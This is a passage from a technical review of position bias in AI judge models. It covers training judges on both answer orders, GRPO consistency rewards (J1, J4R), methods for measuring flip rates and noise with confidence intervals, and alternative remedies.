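| None | 70.2% | 68.2% |
| Noisy labels | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Repaired labels, full set | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Repaired labels, same size as the noisy set | – | 88.9% |

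In the second experiment, halving the repaired data lowered the result by only half a point, so the size of the dataset explains little of REPAIR's advantage. Having both copies of each comparison may not explain much of it either. If the repaired set contains every comparison in both orders, a random half of it would keep both copies for fewer than a third of the remaining comparisons. Cleaner labels and fewer ties would then be more likely explanations. Repair also did better on search results from MS MARCO, a collection of web queries, with consistency of 85.9% against 81.1% for noisy labels.

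Repairing the labels did not increase the judges' agreement with people. In the first experiment, agreement was 70.3% with noisy labels and 70.1% with repaired ones. The size-matched judge scored 69.1%, compared with 71.3% for the judge trained on noisy labels.

The row for noisy labels is more troubling. The model, data and stated settings are the same in both experiments, yet consistency differs by 8.8 points, three times the benefit of repair in the first experiment. The untrained model's score differs by only two points, so a different sample of test questions probably isn't the main reason. Liu and colleagues trained with batches of 8 records and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so their runs may vary more than JudgeLM's. Still, 8.8 points is more than the 5.44 that JudgeLM gained from swapping. Zhu and colleagues report one figure per set-up, with no spread across repeated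 runs, and so do Park and colleagues. The LLaMA comparison makes it more likely that JudgeLM's improvement was real, but the reported gain could easily be off by several points.

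## Reinforcement learning with both orders

Developers now often use reinforcement learning to train judges that reason in writing before they decide. Adding swapped copies to this training has made judges only slightly more consistent, and not on every test. Connecting the two orders, either in the reward or when comparing judgments, has worked better. But the most consistent 7-billion-parameter judge described below changes its verdict on nearly a fifth of hard pairs when the answers are swapped.

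### How GRPO trains a judge

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training prompt, it works like this:

1. The judge writes several judgments of the same two answers, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A rule gives each judgment a reward, for example 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
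4. An update makes judgments with positive advantages more probable and judgments with negative advantages less probable.

A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and training often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples five judgments per prompt. If three are right, the mean reward is 0.6, and each right judgment gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22.

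Swapped copies are easier to build for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning because the judge writes new reasoning for each order. Nobody has to edit phrases like "the first response" in an existing explanation.

In GRPO, a judge learns nothing from a group of judgments that all earn the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a judge always picks the first slot on some pair, all its judgments are right in one order and wrong in the other, so it learns nothing from either order's group. Ordinary GRPO therefore gets no signal from the pairs with the strongest position bias, unless the judge occasionally picks the other slot.

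### Four ways to use the second order

Developers who train on both orders can bring in the second one in four ways:

- As a separate example. The swapped copy is one more training prompt with its own group, and it may come up many steps later.
- In the same batch. Both copies contribute to one update, but each still has its own group.
- Through a consistency reward. A judgment earns its reward only if the judge is also right in the other order.
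- In one comparison group. The program compares each judgment with judgments from both orders. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, add this pooled advantage to the ordinary one.

Suppose a judge that favors the first slot writes four judgments in each order. Three are correct when the winner comes first, and one is correct when the winner comes second. To compute the consistency reward, the program has to pair judgments across the two orders. In this example, it pairs the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, and only one pair is correct in both orders.

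| Design | Advantages, winner first | Advantages, winner second | Push towards the winner, first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | right +0.58, wrong −1.73 | right +1.73, wrong −0.58 | 1.73 / 1.73 |
| One pooled group | right +1, wrong −1 | right +1, wrong −1 | 1.50 / 1.50 |
| Sum of both, as in J4R | right +1.58, wrong −2.73 | right +2.73, wrong −1.58 | 3.23 / 3.23 |
| Consistency reward | matched right +1.73, all others −0.58 | matched right +1.73, all others −0.58 | 0.58 / 1.73 |

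The first row also covers copies in the same batch, since their advantages are the same. The last column is the sum of how strongly the four judgments raise the winner's log-odds, with each verdict treated as a single random choice.

The first three designs push the judge equally hard in both orders, which raises the content margin but leaves the position offset unchanged. Under the consistency reward, two right judgments in the easy order count against the judge because their partners were wrong. This reward pushes three times as hard in the order where the judge does badly, so the offset shrinks as well.

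### What each reward does to the offset

The same comparison works for any content margin s and position offset o. The judge is right with probability sigmoid(s + o) in one order and sigmoid(s − o) in the other. Training on both orders with an ordinary accuracy reward maximises the average of these two probabilities, while the consistency reward maximises their product. For an offset of 0.5, the slopes of the two rewards with respect to the offset are:

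| Content margin | Accuracy reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefers the right answer) | −0.043 | −0.099 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0 | −0.058 |
| −1 (prefers the wrong answer) | +0.043 | −0.013 |

A negative slope means training shrinks the offset. With the accuracy reward, this happens only on pairs where the judge already prefers the right answer. Where it prefers the wrong one, training makes the offset larger, because a judge that is wrong in both orders gets no reward, while one that always picks the first slot is right half the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of these slopes but not their sign.

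Supervised fine-tuning on both orders doesn't have this problem, because its loss penalises the offset on every pair. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward therefore loses part of the benefit of the swapped copies. The consistency reward restores it, although its effect is weak on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong.

### A controlled comparison on 22,000 pairs

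J1 is the most direct test of these designs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22,000 artificial pairs. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original prompt. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was an incorrect solution. The way the researchers built each pair determined its label, so the labels contain no position bias from annotators.

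One judge was trained on each pair in a single random order. A second was trained on both orders in the same batch, with the accuracy reward. A third was trained with the consistency reward. The judges were tested on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench.

| Judge | PPE: flip rate | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flip rate | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
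|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8 billion | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Random single order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| Both orders, 70 billion | 21.9% | 61.2% | 20.6% | 60.0% |

On PPE, the second order made no difference to the flip rate. Based on the analysis of the accuracy reward, this may be because the pairs are hard. The 8-billion-parameter judges are right on them less than 60% of the time, so many pairs enlarge the offset and counteract those that shrink it. The consistency reward cut the flip rate by 8.1 points, or about 1,000 pairs, which is far too many to be explained by chance in the test sample.

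The share of pairs whose verdict flipped with the answer order fell by 8.1 points, while the share that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share it got wrong in both rose by 3.3. This still raises average accuracy for anyone who runs the judge in only one order, because a verdict that flips is right only half the time.

On JudgeBench, by contrast, most of the improvement came from adding the second order. Flips fell from 115 pairs to 97 with the second order, and to 91 with the consistency reward as well. But the benchmark is small, and the whole effect of the second order is 18 pairs.

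Other runs in J1 help show how much these scores vary for unrelated reasons. Whitehouse and colleagues made small changes to the both-order recipe, such as adding a reward for correct formatting or rewording the prompt, and these versions had position-consistent accuracy between 39.4% and 44.9% on JudgeBench. The single-order judge scored 36.6%, below that range, which suggests that the second order did help on this benchmark. With the consistency reward, the score was 45.4%, barely above the range. PPE is much larger and gives better evidence for the consistency reward.

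A slot preference also seems to have remained after all three kinds of training. On JudgeBench, each trained 8-billion-parameter judge was 11 to 12 points more accurate in one order than in the other. The both-order judge was more accurate in the opposite order from the other two. On PPE, accuracy differed by less than a point between the two orders, but the order was random, so any slot preference would mostly cancel out.

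The consistency reward may slightly reduce accuracy. The both-order judge scored 59.2% on PPE in one order and 58.4% in the other, against 58.4% and 58.2% with the consistency reward, an average loss of half a point. Minor variants of the recipe ranged from 58.3% to 59.7% in the first of these orders, so the loss could easily be noise. Still, a developer who compared the two judges on single-order accuracy would choose the both-order judge, which flips on 8 percentage points more of the pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model in J1's main results is the both-order judge, without the consistency reward.

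A low flip rate alone would be just as misleading. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm, flipped on 25.7% of PPE pairs, fewer than any of the 8-billion-parameter J1 judges above. But it was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs.

The reported flip rates also seem slightly too low for some judges. Given its accuracy, the both-order judge must have been right in exactly one order on about 39% of PPE pairs, but its reported flip rate is 36.8%. Verdicts that the program couldn't read might explain the difference. The judge with the consistency reward has almost no gap, so that reward may have reduced unreadable verdicts as well.

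J1 reports one run per design, and the judge trained on both orders had twice as many prompts. More training would normally favour that judge, so its failure to improve on PPE is stronger evidence against a benefit from using both orders. Model size mattered more than any of these choices. The 70-billion-parameter judge flipped its verdict less often with the plain accuracy reward than the smaller one did with the consistency reward.

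### Other consistency rewards

J1's reward requires the judge to be correct in both orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards agreement separately from accuracy. Each judgment earns +1 or −1 for accuracy, and +λ if the matching judgment in the other order names the same answer or −λ if it doesn't. It also earns small rewards for length and format. The method then computes advantages over both orders together.

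This bonus ignores the label, so its weight, λ, needs to be set carefully. Two wrong judgments that agree receive a total reward of −2 + 2λ, while a flip receives −2λ. If λ is above 0.5, being consistently wrong therefore earns a higher reward than flipping. Zheng and colleagues report that their method reduced bias more than strong alternatives did across seven benchmarks, four of which test judges.

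*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) describes a way to get a judgment in the second order with less computation. Its judge compares answers that contain images. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks the claims against the descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the answers. The training program copies each of 32 judgments and swaps the two answers, along with every reference to them in the steps before the evaluation. The judge then rewrites only the evaluation and the scores, and earns a reward if it still prefers the same answer.

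This avoids most of the writing, but it tests only the last part of the reasoning. If the judge describes the first answer's images more carefully than the second's, the copy keeps that uneven description and attaches it to the other slot, so the consistency check can't detect the bias.

### Pooling both orders into one group

Xu and colleagues designed J4R to fix what they see as the main weakness of training on swapped copies, which is that nothing links a pair to its swapped copy. They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths and logical reading problems.

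The method samples 16 judgments in each order. Each judgment's advantage is the sum of one computed from the 16 judgments in its own order, as in ordinary GRPO, and one computed from all 32. The pooled advantage helps when the judge always picks whichever answer comes first. In that case the ordinary advantages are all zero, but the pooled ones are +1 in the order where the judge is right and −1 in the order where it is wrong.

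Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on the same pairs. In the single-order run, the winning answer came first in half of the pairs. The flip rates below are 100% minus the reported consistency.

| Training | Relative time | JudgeBench: flip rate | JudgeBench: right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: flip rate | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.1% | 49.1% | 31.4% | 37.7% |
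| Single order, 32 judgments | 1 | 26.6% | 52.0% | 24.5% | 41.3% |
| Both orders, 16 each | 1 | 24.0% | 51.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |
| Both orders, 32 each | 2 | 22.3% | 51.7% | 22.1% | 42.0% |
| Pooled advantage only | 1 | 30.6% | 49.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% |
| Pooled plus ordinary (J4R) | 1 | 18.9% | 56.9% | 19.5% | 45.0% |

With training time held equal, adding swapped copies as separate training examples lowered the flip rate on JudgeBench but raised it on ReasoningJudgeBench (1,483 pairs). With twice the training time, it lowered the flip rate on both. But the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders hardly changed, so most of the pairs that stopped flipping were now judged wrong in both orders.

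J4R did better than the single-order run on every measure without taking longer. On JudgeBench, its verdict changed with the answer order on 27 fewer pairs and was right in both orders on 17 more. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its verdict changed on 74 fewer pairs.

The reason is less clear. In the worked example above, pooling doesn't move the offset. The extra signal from pairs where the judge always picks the same slot may explain it, but Xu and colleagues don't report how common those pairs are.

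The result also depends on the number of judgments. On ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R was consistent on 74.9% of pairs with 16 judgments in total, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. Ordinary GRPO on a single order reached 75.5% with 32. J4R's advantage appears only with 32 or 64 judgments, and the jump between 24 and 32 suggests that results vary by several points from run to run.

The run with the pooled advantage alone is also odd. Xu and colleagues argue that it fails because right judgments in the weaker order get too little credit when the program compares them with those from the stronger order. Their example misprints the pooled advantage of such a judgment as 1.732, when the formula gives 0.285, but their combined figure uses the correct value. The argument is sound, but it only explains why the judge would learn more slowly. This judge scored almost the same as the untrained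 one on all four measures, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting judge to imitate written judgments from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with equal numbers of labels for each slot. This did worse than any form of GRPO they tested. The flip rate rose from 31.1% to 37.1% on JudgeBench and from 31.4% to 42.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Balancing the labels was evidently not enough to make the imitated reasoning consistent.

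Neither J1 nor J4R compares a consistency reward with pooling on the same model. Zheng and colleagues use both, but a developer choosing only one has no direct evidence about which is better.

### Balanced slots without consistency

Some studies measure only how often a judge picks the first or second answer. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of Chinese creative writing from Qwen3-32B-Base. They began with supervised fine-tuning on judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and trained on both orders of each. The new judge nevertheless favoured the second answer, whereas Claude had favoured the first.

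GRPO on both orders then moved the share of first-slot choices to about 50%, which removed the judge's overall lean toward one slot. A judge with no overall lean can still change its verdict often when the answers are swapped, and Jia and colleagues don't report how often this happened. MJ1's evidence has the same limit. Its judge picked the first slot about twice as often as the second before the consistency reward was added, and nearly equally often afterwards.

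Jia and colleagues noticed that the share of verdicts for the first slot still varied a lot between batches, so they gave more weight to correct verdicts for whichever slot the judge was choosing less often. If the judge picks the first slot 60% of the time in a batch, correct verdicts for the first slot are weighted by 0.8 and those for the second by 1.2. This made the share steadier, but a steady share isn't quite the right goal. Even a perfect judge's share would vary, because the winner comes first in half the records of a shuffled batch of 64, give or take about six percentage points.

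Jia and colleagues' method may also have removed the most position-biased cases from training. To fill each batch with prompts the judge could learn from, they dropped those on which its judgments were all right or all wrong. If the program treats each order as its own prompt, a pair on which the judge always picks the first slot is dropped in both orders, because the judgments are all right in one order and all wrong in the other. Late in training, this filter was discarding more than 95% of prompts, which slowed training so much that they stopped it early.

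Position bias can also grow during training if a judge learns from its own verdicts. In Ou, Zheng and colleagues' *SERL* (2025), a single model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. *SERL* ranks the answers by their wins, then rewards the model as a writer when its answer ranks high and as a judge when its verdict agrees with the ranking.

When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order, the judge developed a preference for the second slot, as expected, because no outside label can correct it. If the judge picks the second answer in all four comparisons, that answer moves up the ranking, and the judge is then rewarded for agreeing with that ranking. With two comparisons in each order, always picking the second answer produces a 2–2 draw.

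The model trained without swapping also wrote worse summaries, winning 42.5% of comparisons against the full version, with ties counted as half. In story writing it won 48.7%, which is close to even. These figures measure the quality of the model's writing, not the judge's flip rate, so they show only that position bias in a judge can harm the model it trains.

### Rewards that never compare the two orders

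Plain GRPO did little for consistency in *ConsistRM*. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on human preference labels and measured how often it was right in both orders. The average over RewardBench and JudgeBench rose only from 59.9% to 61.3%. If the separately reported RewardBench accuracies hold for both orders, the flip rate on RewardBench fell only from about 18% to 17%.

The paper's own method reached 65.2%, with an implied flip rate of about 12% on RewardBench, even though its rewards never compare the two orders. It uses no human labels. Instead, the judge writes eight judgments for each pair, and the program combines their average verdict with the labels from earlier rounds to make a new label. Each judgment gets a reward for matching that label and a small bonus if its reasoning resembles that of the others. This probably makes the judge more decisive, so fewer pairs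 have a margin so small that answer order can change the verdict.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to ignore another irrelevant cue also reduces position bias. Wang and colleagues trained models on two-option questions that came with claims such as "90% of people choose X". Half the claims pointed to the right answer and half to a wrong one, so following them brought no benefit. Swap augmentation uses the same principle, but Wang and colleagues applied it only to claims about popular opinion and tested answer position without training on it.

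Little of the benefit carried over. On new subjects, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right answer came second and stayed above 90% when it came first. On the subjects used in training, accuracy when the right answer came second rose from 41.0% to 63.0%. But a developer can't rely on training a judge to ignore something else if the judge also needs to ignore answer order on unfamiliar questions.

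The study also shows why the training data has to be balanced. When Wang and colleagues trained only on misleading claims, the model learned to distrust all claims, and the share of answers that stayed the same after a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. Similarly, if a developer tried to correct a judge's preference for the first slot by putting most winning answers second, the judge could learn to prefer the second slot instead.

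## Testing a trained judge for remaining order sensitivity

To measure the order sensitivity that remains after training, testers run the judge on both orders of answer pairs it hasn't seen. They also repeat some queries unchanged, because some of the verdict changes between orders are usually noise.

### The procedure

1. Set aside the test pairs before training. Some should come from the training tasks and others from tasks that the training data doesn't contain, since training shrinks the offset only where the changed weights have an effect.
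2. Sort the pairs by closeness, using information from outside the judge, such as graded human labels, the share of annotators who agreed, or another model's scores. Testers who sort by the judge's own confidence will find flips among the unconfident pairs almost by definition.
3. Build both prompts for each pair and check that the answers really changed places, as *What Proves You Wrong* did automatically for 1,200 pairs. If the program fails to swap them, the two queries are identical and the judge looks better than it is.
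4. Run each order at least twice, with the prompt and settings that the judge will have in use.
5. Compare one run from each order to get an outcome for each pair, and count how often the judge picked the first slot twice and the second slot twice. Compare runs of the same order to measure noise.
6. Report flip rates and accuracy for each group of pairs, with confidence intervals.

Outputs with no readable verdict need their own category. In one pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs had no readable verdict because they hit the length limit first. Forcing a fixed output format nearly eliminated the problem.

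### Close pairs and new tasks

*What Proves You Wrong* shows how much the flip rate depends on how closely matched a pair is. Four models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every pair of proposals for the same set in both orders. A pair counted as order-sensitive if the winner changed or either verdict was a tie. The measure of closeness is the strength gap from a Bradley-Terry fit.

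| Models compared | Strength gap | Order-sensitive pairs, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 72 (36.0%) |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.55 | 61 (30.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 1.47 | 39 (19.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 1.99 | 39 (19.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.02 | 23 (11.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.54 | 16 (8.0%) |

The gap isn't fully independent of the flips because the fit uses the same judge's consistent verdicts, but human annotators ranked the four models in the same order. The overall rate of 20.8% understates the problem for a developer comparing two similar models, where the rate is above 30%.

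A new task may also contain more close pairs than the training tasks did, so testers need to look at closeness and novelty together. Here is an invented judge that flips on 91 of 350 held-out pairs:

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 6 of 110 (5%) | 26 of 65 (40%) | 32 of 175 (18%) |
| New tasks | 21 of 85 (25%) | 38 of 90 (42%) | 59 of 175 (34%) |

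The judge's flip rate is 18% on familiar tasks and 34% on new ones. The new tasks have more close pairs, but this explains little of the difference, because their flip rate would still be 31% with the same mix of clear and close pairs as the familiar tasks. The main problem is that the judge flips on a quarter of the clear pairs in new tasks, so its training to ignore position has only partly carried over.

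### A confidence interval for 350 pairs

For a flip rate p measured on n pairs, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 91 flips in 350 pairs, the flip rate is 26% and the margin of error is 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 21.4% to 30.6%. Treating the 700 ordered rows as separate observations would wrongly shrink the margin to 3.2 points, because the two rows of a pair together give only one observation of whether the judge flipped. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,850 pairs.

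Small groups give much wider intervals. The Wilson interval, a version of the formula that works better for small counts, gives 2.5–11.4% for the 6 flips in 110 pairs above and 16.8–34.8% for the 21 in 85. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference on clear pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge that never flips on 350 pairs could still have a true flip rate of up to about 0.9%.

These formulas assume the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several share a prompt. A bootstrap can allow for this. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's pairs, recalculates the flip rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval. In *What Proves You Wrong*, resampling the 200 sets of papers instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals for model strength by 11–27%.

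To compare two judges on the same pairs, testers need to count the pairs on which only one judge flipped. In J1, the judge trained on both orders flipped on 97 JudgeBench pairs, and the judge with the consistency reward flipped on 91. Suppose the first judge alone flipped on 23 pairs and the second alone on 17. The difference is 6 pairs, with an interval from −6 to 18, so the test wouldn't show which judge is more consistent.

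Each of these intervals describes one trained judge and doesn't include the variation between training runs, which may have reached 8.8 points in *Aligning with Logic*. To find out whether swap augmentation works, researchers need to train each version several times.

### Separating order effects from noise

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, measured how often models that judge edited images reverse their verdicts when the order is swapped and when the identical query is repeated. Each judge compared 616 pairs of edits and could call a tie. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% on a repeat, which was the highest repeat rate among the five main judges (the lowest was 1.0%). A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% after a swap and 1.2% on a repeat. For both Qwen judges, noise can explain only a small part of the reversals after a swap.

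Subtracting the noise rate from the flip rate has a precise meaning. Suppose that a judge names answer *a* with probability p when *a* comes first and q when *a* comes second, and that it never calls a tie. The chance of two different verdicts is then

- 2p(1 − p) for two runs with *a* first,
- 2q(1 − q) for two runs with *a* second,
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one run in each order.

The third figure minus the average of the first two is (p − q)². The flip rate therefore exceeds the noise rate by the average of (p − q)² across pairs, which is zero only if order doesn't affect any verdict.

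For Qwen3.5, the excess is about 50 points, so order typically moves the probability of a verdict by about 70 points. GPT-OSS-120b, the summary judge described earlier, flipped on 23.7% of pairs after a swap and 14.9% when the identical call was repeated. Its excess is only 8.8 points, but that still corresponds to a typical shift of about 30 points.

Noise in the verdicts can mask a sizeable order effect because the flip rate exceeds the noise rate by only the square of p − q. If p is 70% and q is 50%, the judge gives different verdicts 50% of the time after a swap and 46% of the time on a repeat, so a 20-point order effect adds only 4 points to the flip rate. Delta bias is more sensitive here because the gap between how often the judge picks the first slot twice and how often it picks the second slot twice averages p − q, however noisy the judge is. Opposite biases on different pairs still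 cancel out, though.

Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same query even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* repeated each query ten times at temperature zero. In its pilots, two runs of the same query disagreed roughly 3% to 8% of the time. In the larger study, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The likely causes are rounding differences when a server processes many requests together and small differences between machines, but the study didn't test them.

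Noise is also concentrated in a minority of pairs. In the larger study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. If these are mostly close pairs, as the paper assumes, subtracting the overall noise rate from the flip rate on close pairs would exaggerate the effect of order. Testers should therefore measure noise separately for each group.

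Caching can also distort the comparison. If a provider stores its answer to a query and returns it when the query is repeated, the judge looks less noisy than it is, and too much of the disagreement after a swap is attributed to answer order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests adding a short meaningless string to each query to prevent this.

The same paper describes position bias as "ruled out" for one pair of models, partly because the judge's noise rate was almost the same in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). Noise rates don't measure position bias, so the better evidence is that the same model won overall in both orders. But one model was clearly stronger, and the paper acknowledges that some bias could remain on closer pairs.

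### The Rubric-ARM audit

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares five trained judges on six tests, using three answer orders for each test: the original order, every pair flipped, and a random order. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, was trained on shuffled answer orders. It writes a list of criteria for the prompt, then uses them to compare the answers. The table gives accuracy on two of the tests, and its last column gives the gap between each judge's highest and lowest of the three scores, averaged over all six tests.

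| Judge | PPE-IFEval: original / flipped / random | InfoBench: original / flipped / random | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 / 75.8 / 51.0 | 62.3 / 74.2 / 68.2 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen | 54.8 / 50.4 / 55.2 | 81.8 / 69.9 / 71.3 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek | 52.8 / 54.7 / 51.0 | 78.3 / 68.4 / 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 / 67.2 / 67.0 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 80.8 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 / 71.0 / 70.8 | 86.1 / 87.9 / 86.1 | 1.3 |

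RRM-7B's scores in the two fixed orders show a strong preference for one slot. Testing in random order averages this preference out, so its score of 51.0% there looks like guessing.

The random-order score also gives a rough idea of the noise. About half the pairs are in each order, so accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed-order scores. On FollowBench, another of the tests, RRM-7B scored 53.8% and 64.7% in the fixed orders but 65.5% in random order, six points above their average. Gaps of a few points could therefore be noise, but a 46-point gap is too large to explain that way.

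RRM-7B probably had trouble on PPE-IFEval because it could hardly tell the better answer from the worse one, and its preference for one answer position decided the verdict instead. On ordinary chat, where it was right on 77.7% of pairs in random order, its accuracy differed by only 8.2 points between the two fixed orders. But low accuracy alone doesn't produce a large gap, since both RM-R1 judges were also near 50% on PPE-IFEval and their scores in the two fixed orders differed by less than five points.

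The audit would be strong evidence for shuffling if the other judges had trained without it, but their papers don't show whether they did. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM, describes a pool of about 420,000 training pairs and a reward of +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise. The prompt tells the judge to avoid being influenced by answer order. The paper gives the sources and proportions of the training data, but not which answer came first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same reward in *RM-R1*. They first trained the Qwen version on reasoning written by stronger models, while the DeepSeek version went straight to reinforcement learning. Their definition of a training record allows either answer to be the better one, but doesn't specify how often the better answer comes first.

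If the winner had always been in the same slot during RRM's training, the judge would have scored close to 100% in one order and close to 0% in the other on RewardBench's chat pairs. RRM-7B scored 73.9% and 82.1%, which rules out this worst case. Its training data could still have been somewhat unbalanced, or its slot preference could have come from the starting model.

The Rubric-ARM paper says that shuffling "greatly helps reduce position bias", but the audit has no version of Rubric-ARM trained without shuffling. The closest thing to a control is Rubric-RM, a similar judge trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Its average gap was already only 2.5 points, so Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning could have reduced the gap by little more than a point.

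Writing criteria before judging may also reduce order sensitivity. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), GPT-5 judged pairs of images with 88.7% accuracy in one order and 56.1% in the other, a gap of 32.6 points. Giving it automatically written criteria reduced the gap to 28.2 points, and basing the criteria on examples of human preferences reduced it to 9.3. These reductions required no training, so Rubric-ARM's stability could come partly from its criteria.

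Neither paper reports how often individual verdicts flipped. Accuracy in the two orders only sets limits on the flip rate. On PPE-IFEval, the rate could be anywhere from 46% to 95% for RRM-7B and from 1% to 57% for Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM's judge samples its output at temperature 1, so it probably flips on some pairs from noise alone. The audit did not repeat any queries, so we can't tell how many.

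The audit shows that a judge trained on shuffled pairs can have almost no overall slot preference, even on a test where another judge has a very strong one. It would take a controlled comparison like J1's to find out whether shuffling was the cause, or whether training on both orders would have worked better.

### From symptom to remedy

Flip rates by slot, closeness and task usually let testers narrow down the cause. Testers should also check accuracy on the pairs where the judge picks the same winner in both orders. On such pairs, four judges in Huang and colleagues' study matched human preferences 83–93% of the time. Qwen3.5 picked the same winner in both orders on only 31% of pairs, and 36.7% of those verdicts matched human preferences. Accuracy that far below 50% is a reason to look for a mistake in how the program reads the verdicts, as well as for a fault in the judge.

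| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours one slot throughout | An offset from the starting model that training was too short to remove, or more winners in one slot of the training data | Count the labels for each slot after all filtering and correct any imbalance. Train for longer on both orders, or add a consistency reward |
| It flips only on close pairs | A content margin smaller than the remaining offset | Add difficult pairs with reliable labels, or use a larger model. Allow ties if the answers are about equally good |
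| It flips only on new tasks, including on clear pairs | An offset that training reduced only on familiar tasks | Add pairs from the new tasks in both orders, then test on yet another task |
| It has high consistency but low accuracy | Wrong labels, or a shortcut such as preferring the longer answer | Check the labels and add pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. More swapped copies won't help |
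| It flips almost as often on identical queries | Mostly sampling noise | Lower the temperature, or take a majority vote over several runs |

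## Other ways to get verdicts that do not depend on order

If a swap-trained judge still changes its verdict when the answers swap places, its developer can change the training loss, the model, or how the judge is run. In the table, a call is one input read by the model, and the fourth column assumes that ten answers to one prompt must all be compared with each other.

| Method | What changes | Calls for one pair | Calls for ten answers | Same verdict in both orders? |
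|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | Training | 1 | 45 | More often, but not guaranteed |
| Antisymmetric score | The model's output | 2 | 10 | Always |
| Pointwise judging | Prompt and training | 2 | 10 | Always, but the scores can tie |
| Two-order judging | How the judge is run | 2 | 90 | Always |
| Statistical correction | The ranking made from the verdicts | 1 | 45 | No, it corrects only the ranking |

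### A penalty when the two orders disagree

A consistency loss is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the judge's outputs for the two orders move apart. With f(a, b) as the log-odds for the first slot, a simple version is

λ × (f(a, b) + f(b, a))²,

where λ sets the weight. The sum in brackets is twice the position offset o, so the penalty is 4λo². Its pull on the offset is the same at every content margin, whereas the pull from the labels nearly vanishes once the judge is confident. The penalty also needs no label, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled pairs from new tasks.

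The idea comes from work on sentence pairs. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, trained models to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Contradiction works both ways, so they penalised

|log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|,

where c is the model's probability of a contradiction between sentences P and H. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tested it on 100,000 pairs of image captions.

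| Training | Contradiction in one order only | Same, as a share of pairs with any contradiction verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3% | 59.7% |
| Penalty on mirrored training pairs | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Penalty on 100,000 unlabelled caption pairs as well | 1.4% | 26.8% |

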